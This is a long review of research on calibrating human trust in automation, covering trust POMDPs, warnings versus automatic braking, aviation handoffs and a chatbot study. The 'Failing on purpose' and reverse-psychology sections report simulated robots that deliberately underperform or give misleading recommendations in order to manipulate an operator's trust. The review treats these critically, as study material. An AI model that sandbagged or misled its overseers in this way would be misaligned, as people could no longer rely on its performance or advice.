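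An operator who overlooks the correlation may become too confident. Suppose a test result makes a fault four times as likely as no fault, so its probability is 80%. An AI recommendation based only on that result adds no new evidence. If the operator treats it as an independent second opinion, they will multiply the odds by four again and estimate 94%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake. When the person and the AI share little information, the AI's advice helps even people who make the mistake. When they share a moderate amount, advice from a weak AI can make decisions worse. When they share a lot, either the person or the AI should decide alone, so advising the operator is the wrong intervention even if the AI is accurate.

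Errors can also be correlated over time. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the misleading result can then cause another mistake. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found that models predicted later errors better when they included earlier ones, both for coding agents and for agents doing other multi-step tasks. The operator is therefore more likely to need to step in just after an error. With the costs in the braking example, acting becomes better than warning when the probability that the operator needs to step in exceeds about one in 750. If an agent needs correction at one step in 2,000 during normal work but one in 50 after an error, a warning is better during normal work and an automatic stop is better after an error. Using the average probability for the whole session would lead to the same response in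 both cases.

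## How does the choice change when an intervention also affects future trust?

An intervention that is best for one decision can make later decisions worse. A robot that asks for help avoids an interruption now, but its supervisor doesn't see it succeed. A false warning does little harm now, but the driver may ignore the next one. To weigh these effects, a system needs a model of how trust changes and a way to plan over many decisions. Several research groups have used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) for this.

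### How a POMDP works

The grocery robot studied by Mangalindan and colleagues is a small example. Its POMDP has five main parts:

- a hidden state, which is the supervisor's trust, either high or low;
- actions, which are trying a pick alone or asking for help;
- observations, such as whether the supervisor interrupts;
- transition probabilities, which describe how trust changes after each event;
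- a reward, which is the score for each outcome.

The process is "partially observable" because the robot can observe what the supervisor does but not how much they trust it. It is a "Markov" process because the next state depends only on the current state and the latest events.

The robot's belief is the probability that the supervisor's trust is high, and the robot updates it in two steps. Suppose the belief is 0.5 and the robot tries a hard pick. Supervisors allowed hard picks 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low, so if the supervisor lets the robot continue, Bayes' rule first raises the belief to about 0.69.

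The second step accounts for how the outcome changes trust. In the fitted model, a success on a hard pick turns low trust into high trust 64% of the time, so the belief that trust is high rises from 0.69 to 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.64, or about 0.89. A failure turns high trust into low trust 33% of the time, so the belief falls from 0.69 to about 0.46.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief. To find the best one, the planner values each action as

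expected reward now + γ × expected value of the situation that follows.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, as in a one-off comparison of expected values. Otherwise, an action can be worth taking because it changes the operator's trust, or because it reveals how high that trust is.

Planning ahead doesn't always change the choice. It made little difference for the grocery robot, because trying a hard pick with a trusting supervisor was worth only 0.18 points more than asking a distrustful supervisor for help.

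Trust is worth more if the robot is more capable. Suppose the robot succeeds on 85% of hard picks instead of 75%, the other probabilities stay the same, and interruptions leave trust unchanged. Trying alone with a distrustful supervisor then averages 0.84 points, so asking is still better for a single pick. But if four or more hard picks remain, trying alone gives a higher total, because a success is much more likely to win the supervisor's trust than a request is.

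### Changing what the operator sees

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) used a POMDP to decide how much information to show participants. In each mission, participants searched 15 simulated buildings as quickly as they could. Half the buildings contained gunmen. Before entering each building, participants saw a robot's recommendation and chose light or heavy armour. The robot was right 70% of the time, but participants did not know how reliable it was.

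| Armour | No gunmen | Gunmen present |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 3 seconds | 23 seconds, including 20 to recover from injury |
| Heavy | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |

If the robot recommends light armour, obeying it averages 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, while the time with heavy armour is 7. Light armour gives a lower average only if the building is more than 80% likely to be empty. If the robot recommends heavy armour, the time is 7 seconds for obeying and averages 17 for choosing light armour. A participant who has only the recommendation should therefore always wear heavy armour. Obeying every recommendation averages 8 seconds per building, and someone who always knew where the gunmen were would average 5.

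The system could help participants get closer to 5 seconds by showing more evidence. At low transparency, they saw only the robot's report and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot had detected, and high transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

The model has two hidden states, trust and workload, each either high or low. It infers trust from whether participants accept the recommendation and workload from how long they take to respond. The only action that the system controls is the transparency level. The reward combines two penalties, both in seconds:

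total penalty = ζ × (search and recovery time) + (1 − ζ) × (response time).

At ζ = 0.50, a second spent searching or recovering counts the same as a second spent deciding. It counts about ten times as much at ζ = 0.91 and 19 times as much at ζ = 0.95.

Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people, who each did one mission at each transparency level. In most situations, high transparency was the level most likely to turn high trust into low trust, because people could see when the recommendation was wrong. It was also the most likely to keep workload high. At ζ = 0.50, the resulting policy never showed the thermal images, but at the two higher weights it showed them when trust was very likely to be high.

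The researchers then tested the policies on two new groups.

| Participants | Policies tested, one per mission |
|---|---|
| 100 | Fixed high transparency; adaptive, ζ = 0.50; adaptive, ζ = 0.95 |
| 97 | Fixed medium transparency; fixed high transparency; adaptive, ζ = 0.91 |

Fixed high transparency led to the best decisions, but people responded more slowly. All three adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both decision quality and speed. The policy with ζ = 0.91 led to better decisions but slower responses than fixed medium transparency. The adaptive policies therefore traded decision quality against speed, and the weight let the designer choose the balance.

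This doesn't show that tracking trust improved the trade-off. A system that showed the images for a random half of the buildings would probably also fall between low and high transparency. To show that tracking trust helped, the adaptive policy would need to produce better decisions than a random mix with the same average response time, which the experiments did not include. The figures for fixed low transparency also come only from the original 196 people.

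The model's definition of trust may have limited the benefit. People with high trust accepted 98% of recommendations, and people with low trust rejected more than 99%, so the trust estimate is little more than a record of the last choice. A single rejection reduces the probability of high trust from its estimated starting value of 0.87 to about 0.13. The drop is the same whether someone rejects light armour because the images show gunmen or because they distrust the robot.

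A related weakness is that the reward calculation treats people in each trust state as equally likely to accept right and wrong recommendations. It can therefore include the benefit of the images making people more cautious about light armour, but not the benefit of helping them recognise wrong recommendations. Akash and colleagues point out that the model also ignores any direct effect of trust on workload, and that they fitted it to missions with constant transparency, although the adaptive policies sometimes changed transparency rapidly.

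Akash, Jain and Misu (2020), in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, applied the same approach to cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises. Their system could show or hide coloured boxes around vehicles and pedestrians. They varied this information partly because changing a car's physical behaviour makes safety harder to guarantee. They fitted the model to data from ten people in a driving simulator, inferring trust from takeovers and workload from eye movements.

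The reward was +1 when trust matched the car's reliability and −1 when it did not. The car counted as unreliable if it stopped less than five metres before the stop line or crossed it. In the fitted model, the boxes helped keep trust high even when the car was unreliable, perhaps because drivers could make better-informed decisions. The system could therefore earn more reward by hiding the boxes when the car was unreliable, even though that is when the driver most needs to see pedestrians. The reward did not measure safe driving. The planner also discounted future rewards steeply, so a reward one second later counted for only about 37% of its value.

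### Choosing between a disclaimer and a question

In *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*, Herse, Vitale and Williams (2023) gave a system three options: show a disclaimer, ask the user for more information, or do neither. They based the system on an experiment in which 118 people looked for signs of viral pneumonia in X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People changed their first answer on 26% of trials with neither feature, 23% with the disclaimer and 22% with the request. Both features therefore made people slightly less willing to follow the advice. The request collected information about the X-ray but didn't change the recommendation.

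The researchers then built simulated users from these people's answers and compared three ways of choosing a feature.

| How the system chose | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| POMDP | 63% |
| Neither feature at any time | 58% |
| At random | 55% |

Choosing well clearly helped the simulated users, and choosing at random was worse than leaving the features out. But a user who accepted every recommendation would have been right 60% of the time, so the POMDP beat this simple strategy by only three percentage points. The POMDP also needed favourable conditions. Each simulated user judged 2,000 cases, and the system knew the correct answer for half of them.

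The simulation provides little evidence about long-term effects on trust because each user's responses depended on the difficulty of the case and the feature on screen, not on earlier events. The planner also planned only one step ahead. It could improve accuracy by learning which feature suited each user, but not by changing how that user would respond later.

### Changing what the robot does

Chen and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to choose the order in which their robot arm cleared the table. The robot could affect trust only through its actions. Leaving the wine glass to the robot is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time.

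The hidden state was trust on a scale from 1 to 7. To learn how it changes, the researchers had 222 people watch videos of the robot, choose whether to intervene and rate their trust after each object. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, with a larger drop when trust was high. People with more trust intervened less, especially when the robot was moving the glass. Participants rarely stopped it from moving a bottle, even when their trust was low, because dropping a sealed bottle carried no penalty.

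This is why the policy starts with the bottles. A robot that ignored trust went for the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass.

The researchers compared the two robots in an online experiment with 201 people and a laboratory experiment with 20. Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention was unnecessary. The trust-aware robot estimated trust from people's choices and had no access to their ratings. The table shows how much less often people intervened with it.

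| Object | Online, 201 people | Real robot, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Can of fish | 54% less often | 100% less often |
| Wine glass | 31% less often | 71% less often |

Teams with the trust-aware robot also scored significantly higher in both experiments. This is good evidence that the order of tasks can reduce the harm from under-trust. However, neither experiment tested a robot that always moved the easy objects first without estimating trust, and such a robot might have done just as well.

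Average trust over the whole task did not differ significantly between the two robots. An early success raised trust more than a later one, so the other robot also gained trust quickly whenever people let it move the glass. The trust-aware robot had the advantage of earning some trust before the decision where an intervention carried the largest penalty.

Waiting to move the glass also reduced the total reward only slightly. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, successfully lifting every object is worth 7.89 points if the robot moves the glass first and 7.79 if it moves the glass last. The delay is worthwhile if it makes an intervention at the glass even a few percentage points less likely. It would be harder to justify if the most difficult task were urgent, or if the robot had to invent easy tasks to do first.

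### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues explored over-trust only in simulation, with a robot that broke the glass 90% of the time. Their trust model came from real people, some of whom had watched a robot that often failed, but nobody worked with a robot that failed on purpose.

At first, the robot could choose only the order of the objects. It went for the glass first, because people were most likely to step in at the start. The researchers then let it fail on purpose and reduced the reward for each bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The robot now started with the can to test the person's trust. If the person intervened, trust was probably already low, and the robot moved on to the glass. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, which made the person more likely to step in when it reached for the glass last.

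The can example shows how a planner can act to gain information. A planner using Akash and colleagues' approximation would not choose an action for that purpose, because the approximation assumes that the system will know the person's trust after the next step anyway.

Whether deliberate failure is worthwhile depends heavily on the smaller reward for the bottles. Leaving the glass to this robot loses 7.8 points on average. If the robot would otherwise have moved all three bottles successfully, failing with them loses 0.9 points, so deliberate failure is worthwhile only if it makes an intervention at the glass at least 12 percentage points more likely. With the original rewards, failing with the bottles would lose 3 points, and an intervention would have to become about 38 percentage points more likely.

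Over 10,000 simulated runs, the policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. This doesn't show how much the deliberate failures contributed, because the comparison was not with an otherwise identical robot that always did its best.

The result also depends on what the robot could do. It had to attempt every object, and it couldn't tell the person that it was bad with glasses. A robot that could give this warning, or ask the person to take the glass, could avoid most of the loss without dropping any bottles.

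Dropping bottles could also make the person's understanding less accurate. The model represents trust as a single number, so failures with bottles make the person more likely to intervene when the robot reaches for the glass. A real person might conclude only that the robot is bad with bottles and start picking those up themselves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model with separate kinds of trust might be more accurate. Even if deliberate failure worked, it would mislead the operator, which raises a separate question of consent.

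### When the model of the operator is wrong

A long-term policy depends on predicting what people do when they distrust the automation. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated two possibilities. In the "disuse" model, a distrustful person ignores the robot's recommendation and uses their own judgement. In the "reverse psychology" model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

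The simulated team searched 15 sites, and at each one the robot recommended whether to wear protective gear. Trust depended on the robot's record, with a wrong recommendation counting twice as much as a right one. Under the disuse model, the robot recommended the action it rated best. Under the reverse psychology model, it recommended the opposite when trust was low, so that the person would take the action it rated best. The robot could also benefit from reducing trust that was already fairly low, because a person who reliably does the opposite is as easy to influence as one who reliably obeys.

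The table shows the average mission score for an accurate robot when trust starts low, at 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What the person really does when distrustful | Robot assumes own judgement | Robot assumes the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Uses own judgement | −711 | −809 |
| Does the opposite | −878 | −768 |

The wrong assumption loses about 100 points in either case. When trust starts at 0.67, the loss is at most 16 points, because people usually follow the recommendation whichever model is right. The choice of model therefore matters most when an operator trusts the automation too little, which is when a trust-aware policy is supposed to help.

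Guo and colleagues discouraged the misleading recommendations by giving the robot an extra reward for gaining trust. This reward shrank as the mission went on. The robot then gave honest recommendations in most situations, but still misled the person at the last site, where little of the extra reward remained. The extra reward lowered the average score from −768 to −833 if the person really did the opposite of what the robot recommended, but raised it from −809 to −763 if the robot had wrongly assumed they would.

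The evidence for reverse psychology comes from how people treat each other, and the simulation doesn't show that operators treat robots this way. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) makes the more moderate assumption that a distrustful person usually chooses the action they expect to be better, which may be the one the robot recommends. If trust is *t* and the person's own judgement would lead them to the recommended action with probability *p*, they accept it with probability *t* + (1 − *t*)*p*. Someone with trust of 0.4 would accept 88% of recommendations if their own judgement favoured the same action 80% of the time. A system that treated each acceptance as a sign of trust would badly overestimate this person's trust.

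The operator's priorities may also differ from what the designer assumed. In the armour task, a person who cares more about injury than time has good reason to reject light armour even if the robot is right 85% of the time. Bhat and colleagues built a robot that learned from people's choices how they weighed health against time. In simulation, differences between the robot's priorities and the person's reduced trust noticeably only when the task was risky. In an experiment on a risky task, adapting to each person's priorities improved trust and perceived performance when the robot did not already have a good estimate of them.

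The transition probabilities also vary. A success restored low trust 64% of the time on hard grocery picks. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* fitted a similar model to 16 people who could send a robot to deliver medicine or steer it themselves, and there the figure was only 21%. At these rates, restoring trust would take between one and two successes on average in the first task and nearly five in the second. A policy based on the grocery figure would greatly overestimate how quickly trust recovers in the delivery task.

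Some of these probabilities may also reflect correlation rather than causation. In the delivery model, high trust became low 86% of the time after a person chose to steer the robot manually. The researchers suggest that this choice probably reflects a lack of confidence in the robot. A planner that treated manual control as the cause of the drop would wrongly avoid handing tasks back to the operator.

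### Messages and actions in one model

A more capable system would choose between changing what it shows, which was the armour system's only option, and changing what it does, which was the table-clearing robot's. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner that makes this kind of choice but does not model trust. A person and a robot carry a table out of a room, and the person may start turning it the wrong way. At each step, the robot can either turn the table or say something.

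The planner estimates how likely the person is to switch to the robot's way after the robot moves (adaptability) and after it tells them to switch (compliance). If the person seems compliant but not adaptable, the robot should speak rather than move. In an online experiment, everyone switched to the better way when the robot could give commands such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", compared with 60% when it could only move. Trust ratings were similar in both conditions.

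A third version of the robot could say that it thought it knew the best way. This was less effective than a command, and many participants doubted the claim. A planner therefore cannot assume that giving a reason will persuade the operator, especially if the operator cannot check it. The model also treats both traits as fixed during the task, so it cannot represent a person who becomes less willing to listen after bad advice.

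Two planners from 2026 each address part of the problem. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an exploring robot to choose between carrying on alone and alerting its operator. The robot's software learned from 134 recorded missions to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help, without estimating trust. It improved exploration and reduced workload compared with a system that sent an alert whenever the robot stopped making progress. However, training gave at least 6 points for an alert that led to useful help and 1 point for a step of progress without help, with no separate penalty for using the operator's time. The planner *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* does aim to preserve trust while influencing another driver, by keeping the robot's movements predictable, but it chooses only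 among ways of driving and doesn't consider sending a message instead.

A planner that combined messages with task actions would need estimates of how each affects trust. The delivery experiment provides rough estimates for messages that follow a failure.

| Robot's message | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
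| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Denial | 88% | 0% |

The best message depends on the reward as well as these probabilities. In that experiment, a successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100 and a manual delivery earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so letting it drive itself averaged 12.5 points, less than people would have earned by steering it themselves. Relying on the robot would have scored more only if it succeeded more than about 87% of the time. A planner that maximised delivery points could therefore favour the messages that were worst at keeping or restoring trust.

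The grocery robot example shows how a combined model could work. As before, the robot succeeds on 85% of hard picks and the supervisor's trust is low. Besides asking for help or trying alone, it can now explain why the pick should succeed and then try. The explanation takes some of the supervisor's time, which subtracts 0.2 points, and has a 30% chance of turning low trust into high trust before the supervisor decides whether to interrupt. Both figures are illustrative. One more hard pick remains after this one.

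| Robot's choice | Average score on this pick | Chance of high trust at the next pick | Average total for both picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for help | 1.00 | 13% | 2.11 |
| Try without explaining | 0.84 | 23% | 2.03 |
| Explain, then try | 0.94 | 45% | 2.31 |

Asking is best for a single pick, but explaining is best for two because it makes the supervisor more likely to trust the robot on the second. If the explanation works only 10% of the time, like the long explanations in the delivery experiment, the total for explaining falls to 1.99 points and asking is best again. With three hard picks left and that weaker explanation, all three choices average about 3.3 points.

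The decision thus depends on how each intervention affects later trust, which is the hardest part to measure. Asking for help may have no effect on trust, and the figures for explanations come from a small study of a different task. A full model would also include the robot's uncertainty about its own chance of success and the supervisor's workload, since a busy supervisor may not have time for an explanation. To fit this model, researchers would need to randomly vary the messages and task actions that the same operators receive and record many of their later decisions.

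## What do direct comparisons of feedback and corrective action show?

The calculations so far took the effects of messages and of automatic actions from separate experiments. A fairer comparison tests both on the same people in the same task. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) did this with warnings and automatic control in a driving simulator. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, compared automation that suggests taking over a task with automation that takes it over. Ding and colleagues' chatbot study used both warnings and corrected answers.

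These studies don't all provide evidence about trust.

| Study | Feedback | Corrective action | What set off the intervention | Evidence about trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inagaki and Itoh | Spoken warning | Automatic braking or blocked steering | A likely collision | None |
| Vogl and colleagues | Suggestion to switch automation on or off | Automation switches itself on or off | Estimated workload | Questionnaire and eye movements |
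| Ding and colleagues | Warning or explanation | Corrected answer | A gap between two scores, and a researcher's judgement | Score based on acceptance and ratings |

The driving results therefore apply only to the choice between warning the driver and acting. Only the chatbot software was meant to detect over-trust and under-trust, but its scores were unreliable.

### Warnings and automatic control in a driving simulator

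Inagaki and Itoh asked ten students who drove regularly to keep to about 80 km/h on a simulated motorway. Every three seconds a voice gave them a simple sum to answer aloud, which was meant to make them worse at anticipating traffic, like distracted drivers. Each student drove without support, with spoken warnings, and with automatic control.

In one scenario, a display showed that the driver's lane was closed about 450 metres ahead. As the driver prepared to change lanes, a faster car approached from behind in the blind spot. The software either gave a warning or applied a form of hard protection, cancelling the driver's steering to keep the car in its lane.

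In another scenario, the overtaking lane was closed. A fast car cut in front of the driver and then braked sharply because the car ahead of it was slower. The software either gave a warning or applied the brakes.

Each driver met each hazard twice with each kind of support, so every cell in the table covers 20 encounters.

| Hazard | Accidents, no support | Accidents, warning | Accidents, automatic control |
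|---|---|---|---|
| Faster car in the blind spot | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Car cuts in and brakes | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Both kinds of support significantly reduced lane-change accidents. When another car cut in, only automatic braking was significantly better than no support. Braking and the warning differed by just two accidents, though, so this doesn't establish that braking was better than the warning. Even no accidents in 20 independent encounters is compatible with a true accident rate of about 14%.

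The lane-change result is harder to reconcile with Inagaki and Sheridan's equations, in which hard protection always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning. Three accidents happened despite the block. The software intervened only after the driver began steering towards the other car, so it may sometimes have acted too late. The difference between one accident and three could also be chance. Either way, a designer can't assume that a block always works just because the driver can't override it.

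Some of the apparent benefit of both kinds of support may come from practice. Everyone drove without support first, and a student who had just hit a car in the blind spot would probably look more carefully on later drives. The comparison between the warning and automatic control is fairer, because half the students had the warning next and the other half had automatic control.

If practice made no difference, the warning prevented about 92% of lane-change accidents and 71% of accidents with the car that cut in. The 71% figure is close to the 70% response rate in the earlier braking example, but it is based on only seven accidents without support and two with the warning.

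### Why drivers accepted braking more readily than blocked steering

After the drives, the students rated how effective and acceptable each kind of support was. For lane changes, they rated the warning and the block as similarly effective, but the block as significantly less acceptable. For the car that cut in, their ratings of the warning and automatic braking did not differ significantly in effectiveness or acceptability. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that a warning suited the lane change and automatic braking suited the car cutting in.

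One explanation is that the two interventions used different kinds of authority. In *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, Inagaki (2008) sees no serious concern about giving a machine authority to act when a person can't, but expects controversy over giving it authority to stop a person doing what they want. Automatic braking did something the driver had failed to do and would presumably have wanted, whereas the block stopped the driver from doing something they had chosen to do.

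However, the two scenarios also differed in what the driver could see. The car that cut in was directly ahead, so the reason for braking was obvious. The car in the blind spot was hard to notice, so the wheel seemed to resist for no reason. The driver's lane was also closed 450 metres ahead, about 20 seconds away at 80 km/h, and the block was holding the driver in that lane.

The students may therefore have disliked being blocked or not knowing why. A second paper by the same researchers, *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006), supports the latter explanation. It reports that participants did not always appreciate the automatic safety functions when they failed to understand what the automation was trying to do, even though accidents fell. To test the two explanations separately, an experiment would need to block the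 driver's action when the driver can see the hazard, or brake automatically when the driver can't.

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, reached a similar conclusion. Both kinds of support prevented accidents, and drivers' acceptance of them depended on the situation. Drivers accepted actions that the automation started by itself as long as no automation surprise was possible, in which the automation does something its operator doesn't expect or understand. This paper describes the same three conditions and the same kind of simulator, and Nagai had helped collect and analyse the earlier data. It may be a fuller account of the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

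If the problem is surprise, feedback could make corrective action more acceptable. In the 2006 experiment, the automation acted first and informed the driver afterwards. Inagaki and Itoh suggest that it could instead announce its actions as it takes them. They also suggest replacing the block with soft protection.

*Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) compared a warning with soft protection, which stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver override it. Both were effective, but the warning sometimes failed to keep the driver safe, and a driver who reasoned wrongly could weaken the effect of soft protection. For example, if a fast car had just overtaken and a second was close behind it, a driver who saw only the first might think the wheel had stiffened late in response to that car, and steer against the resistance. Even so, drivers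 sometimes prefer soft protection to hard protection, according to *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011).

The 2006 experiment does not address the main argument against automatic action, that the automation may be wrong. The researchers staged the hazards and reported no false warnings or wrongly blocked lane changes, so the comparison in effect rests on the assumption that the software's judgement is perfect. Inagaki and Sheridan later called that assumption too optimistic. A driver stopped from making a safe lane change would probably accept the block even less. False braking could also make drivers less willing to accept automatic braking, which looked good in this experiment partly because it was always justified.

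### What a few simulator drives cannot test

Automatic braking could also change how people drive between emergencies. A driver who expects the car to brake might pay less attention and so need its help more often. Inagaki writes that automatic pre-crash braking was introduced in Japan to reduce the damage from collisions instead of preventing them, because regulators were concerned that drivers would otherwise rely on it too much.

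Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on emergency braking in this way. Most drivers rarely see it work, so they have little experience to base their trust on. They also gain almost nothing by leaving an emergency to the car, because it lasts only a few seconds and they can't do anything useful with the time saved. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is different. Drivers see it work every day, and relying on it lets them relax or concentrate on finding their way.

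This argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement. It also assumes that over-reliance is a deliberate choice made during the emergency, but a driver might become less attentive without deciding to.

In the earlier braking example, drivers needed help in 1% of situations, and the expected loss was 3.37 with warnings and 0.90 with automatic braking. If automatic braking made drivers less attentive and warnings didn't, drivers with automatic braking would have to need help in about 6% of situations before the two losses were equal. Moderate over-reliance would therefore reduce the benefit of automatic braking in this example but not eliminate it.

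An on-road study could test this by following drivers with each system for months and recording both their crashes and their emergencies. The crash rate alone could fall even while drivers were becoming less attentive, because it reflects both the crashes that the brakes prevent and any extra emergencies that over-reliance causes.

### Suggesting a change of control or imposing it

The Army study comes closer to the question of trust. Vogl and colleagues recruited 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once in a desktop simulation: they watched for warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced the fuel in two tanks.

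Automation could take over any of these tasks. The researchers set it to score about 80% on three of them and 85% on the tracking task, which is about as good as a novice or slightly better. Software estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of tasks under way. It chose a task to automate when the estimate was too high and one to return to the aviator when the estimate was too low.

The experiment varied who controlled handoffs and how much information the display showed. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the software made them, and the aviator could neither start nor reverse one. The display was either transparent, with an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for a handoff, or opaque, with only the switches. The extra panel also gave the aviator some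 influence over how the software made its decisions.

Each aviator spent ten minutes with each of the four combinations. The simulation sometimes froze, and the aviators answered questions about three parts of situational awareness: perception of the current state, comprehension of what was going on, and projection of what would happen next.

The researchers reversed the sign of some scores for their analysis. The table restores the original direction, so higher scores mean better performance and awareness.

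| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Radio score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
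| Reported workload (0–100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Viewing time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |
| Reported trust in the system's performance (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The strongest results favour voluntary handoffs, in which the software suggests changes rather than imposing them. With voluntary handoffs, the aviators understood the situation much better and did considerably better on the radio task. It takes some effort to consider each suggestion, but the type of handoff had no significant overall effect on workload.

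Memory may partly explain the comprehension result. One of the questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous period, and people who had operated the switches themselves would have found that easier to answer. With voluntary handoffs, aviators had a better grasp of who was doing what, but their perception of the current readings was slightly but significantly worse.

The forced condition also combined two restrictions, since the software started each change and the aviator couldn't undo it. Automation that takes over a task but lets the operator take it back might avoid some of the harm, much as soft protection does for steering. The study did not test this.

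### Did the transparent display increase workload?

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload, worsened multitasking and warning-light monitoring, and made events harder to anticipate. They recommend opaque displays as the default for demanding flying. Their averages don't support this. Multitasking efficiency was 0.76 and 0.83 with the transparent display, compared with 0.62 and 0.64 with the opaque one. With the transparent display, warning-light scores were also slightly higher on average, and the ability to anticipate events was much better.

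The reversed scores may have caused the confusion. The researchers recorded an efficiency of 0.83 as −0.83 so that a higher number would mean more workload. Anyone who forgot the reversal would wrongly read −0.83 as worse than −0.62. This can't fully explain the confusion, because the projection scores were not reversed.

The overall difference in workload between the two displays was statistically significant, but the aviators' own workload ratings barely differed. One clear disadvantage of the transparent display was lower comprehension, especially with forced handoffs. The study gives reasons to be careful about what a display shows, but it doesn't justify hiding the automation's reasoning by default.

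### What the Army study says about trust

Voluntary handoffs had a significant overall effect on the trust measures, but the effect came mainly from where the aviators looked. After correction for multiple tests, the only individual measure that differed significantly was how long they looked at the fuel task while it was automated. Their questionnaire ratings of trust hardly changed.

Vogl and colleagues treat less checking of an automated task as a sign of more trust, and describe trust in the voluntary condition as better calibrated. The first interpretation is reasonable, although an aviator surprised by a forced handoff might have looked at the fuel tanks to find out what had changed. The evidence does not establish better calibration. The automation was designed to score only about 80% on the fuel task, so some checking was sensible, and an aviator who looked less often might have been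 trusting it too much. The automation's reliability also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment could not test whether trust rose and fell with performance.

The results also apply to operators who are alert and able to respond. Vogl and colleagues reserve forced takeovers for emergencies, such as an imminent collision. None of their conditions included such an emergency, so the support for this exception comes from earlier arguments about incapacitated or slow operators.

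### Corrections and warnings in the chatbot study

Ding and colleagues' software subtracted the chatbot's trustworthiness score from the user's trust score, and classed a large positive gap as over-trust. The hidden researcher could then prompt the language model to correct a flaw in its answer. The researcher did this six times during over-trust, and the gap narrowed every time. Extra explanations narrowed it in only one of four cases. Ding and colleagues conclude that the next version should respond to over-trust with corrections and to under-trust with explanations.

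The perfect record for corrections follows largely from how the software calculates the chatbot's score. The researcher entered each correction as positive evidence before the user had seen the new answer. For positive evidence, the software's rules put about five to nine times as much weight on the chatbot being trustworthy as on it being untrustworthy. All nine corrections in the study, including three during under-trust, therefore raised the chatbot's score.

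Suppose the user's trust score is 0.80 and the chatbot's score is 0.55, a gap of 0.25. If a correction raises the chatbot's score to 0.75 and the user's to 0.85, the gap shrinks to 0.10 even though the user now trusts the chatbot more. In the study, the user's trust score rose after three of the six corrections. An explanation that only added context did not count as new evidence, so the chatbot's score stayed the same and the gap could narrow only if the user's trust fell.

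Raising the chatbot's score can be reasonable, since a correction that works improves the answer and justifies the user's high trust in it. But the score was based on whether the researcher had entered a correction, not on whether the new answer was right.

In one legal session, for example, a correction raised the chatbot's score to 0.730, when the user's trust score was 0.695. The user then noticed an inconsistency in the corrected answer, and their trust score fell to 0.650, which was 0.080 below the chatbot's. Because this gap exceeded the 0.06 threshold for legal tasks, the software classed the user as trusting the chatbot too little, just after they had found a problem with it.

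The finding that users' trust scores stayed the same at 21 of the 26 steps (81%) with only the over-trust warning is also weaker than it looks. The software gave no warning when it classified trust as well calibrated, and the score still stayed the same at 19 of the 29 such steps (66%) without a prompt from the researcher. An unchanged score was therefore the usual outcome with or without a warning. The two percentages come from different situations, so they can't show what the warning did, but they give no sign that it often lowered trust.

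The study had no control group, and the researcher chose when and how to intervene. Eight of the 21 interventions came within two steps of a drop in the user's trust score, so a later rise might have happened anyway. The screen also showed users both scores and whether the software classified their trust as well calibrated, so they may have adjusted their ratings in response to this information as well as to the answers. Ding and colleagues say they did not design the study to establish cause and effect, and propose randomizing the type and timing of interventions in future.

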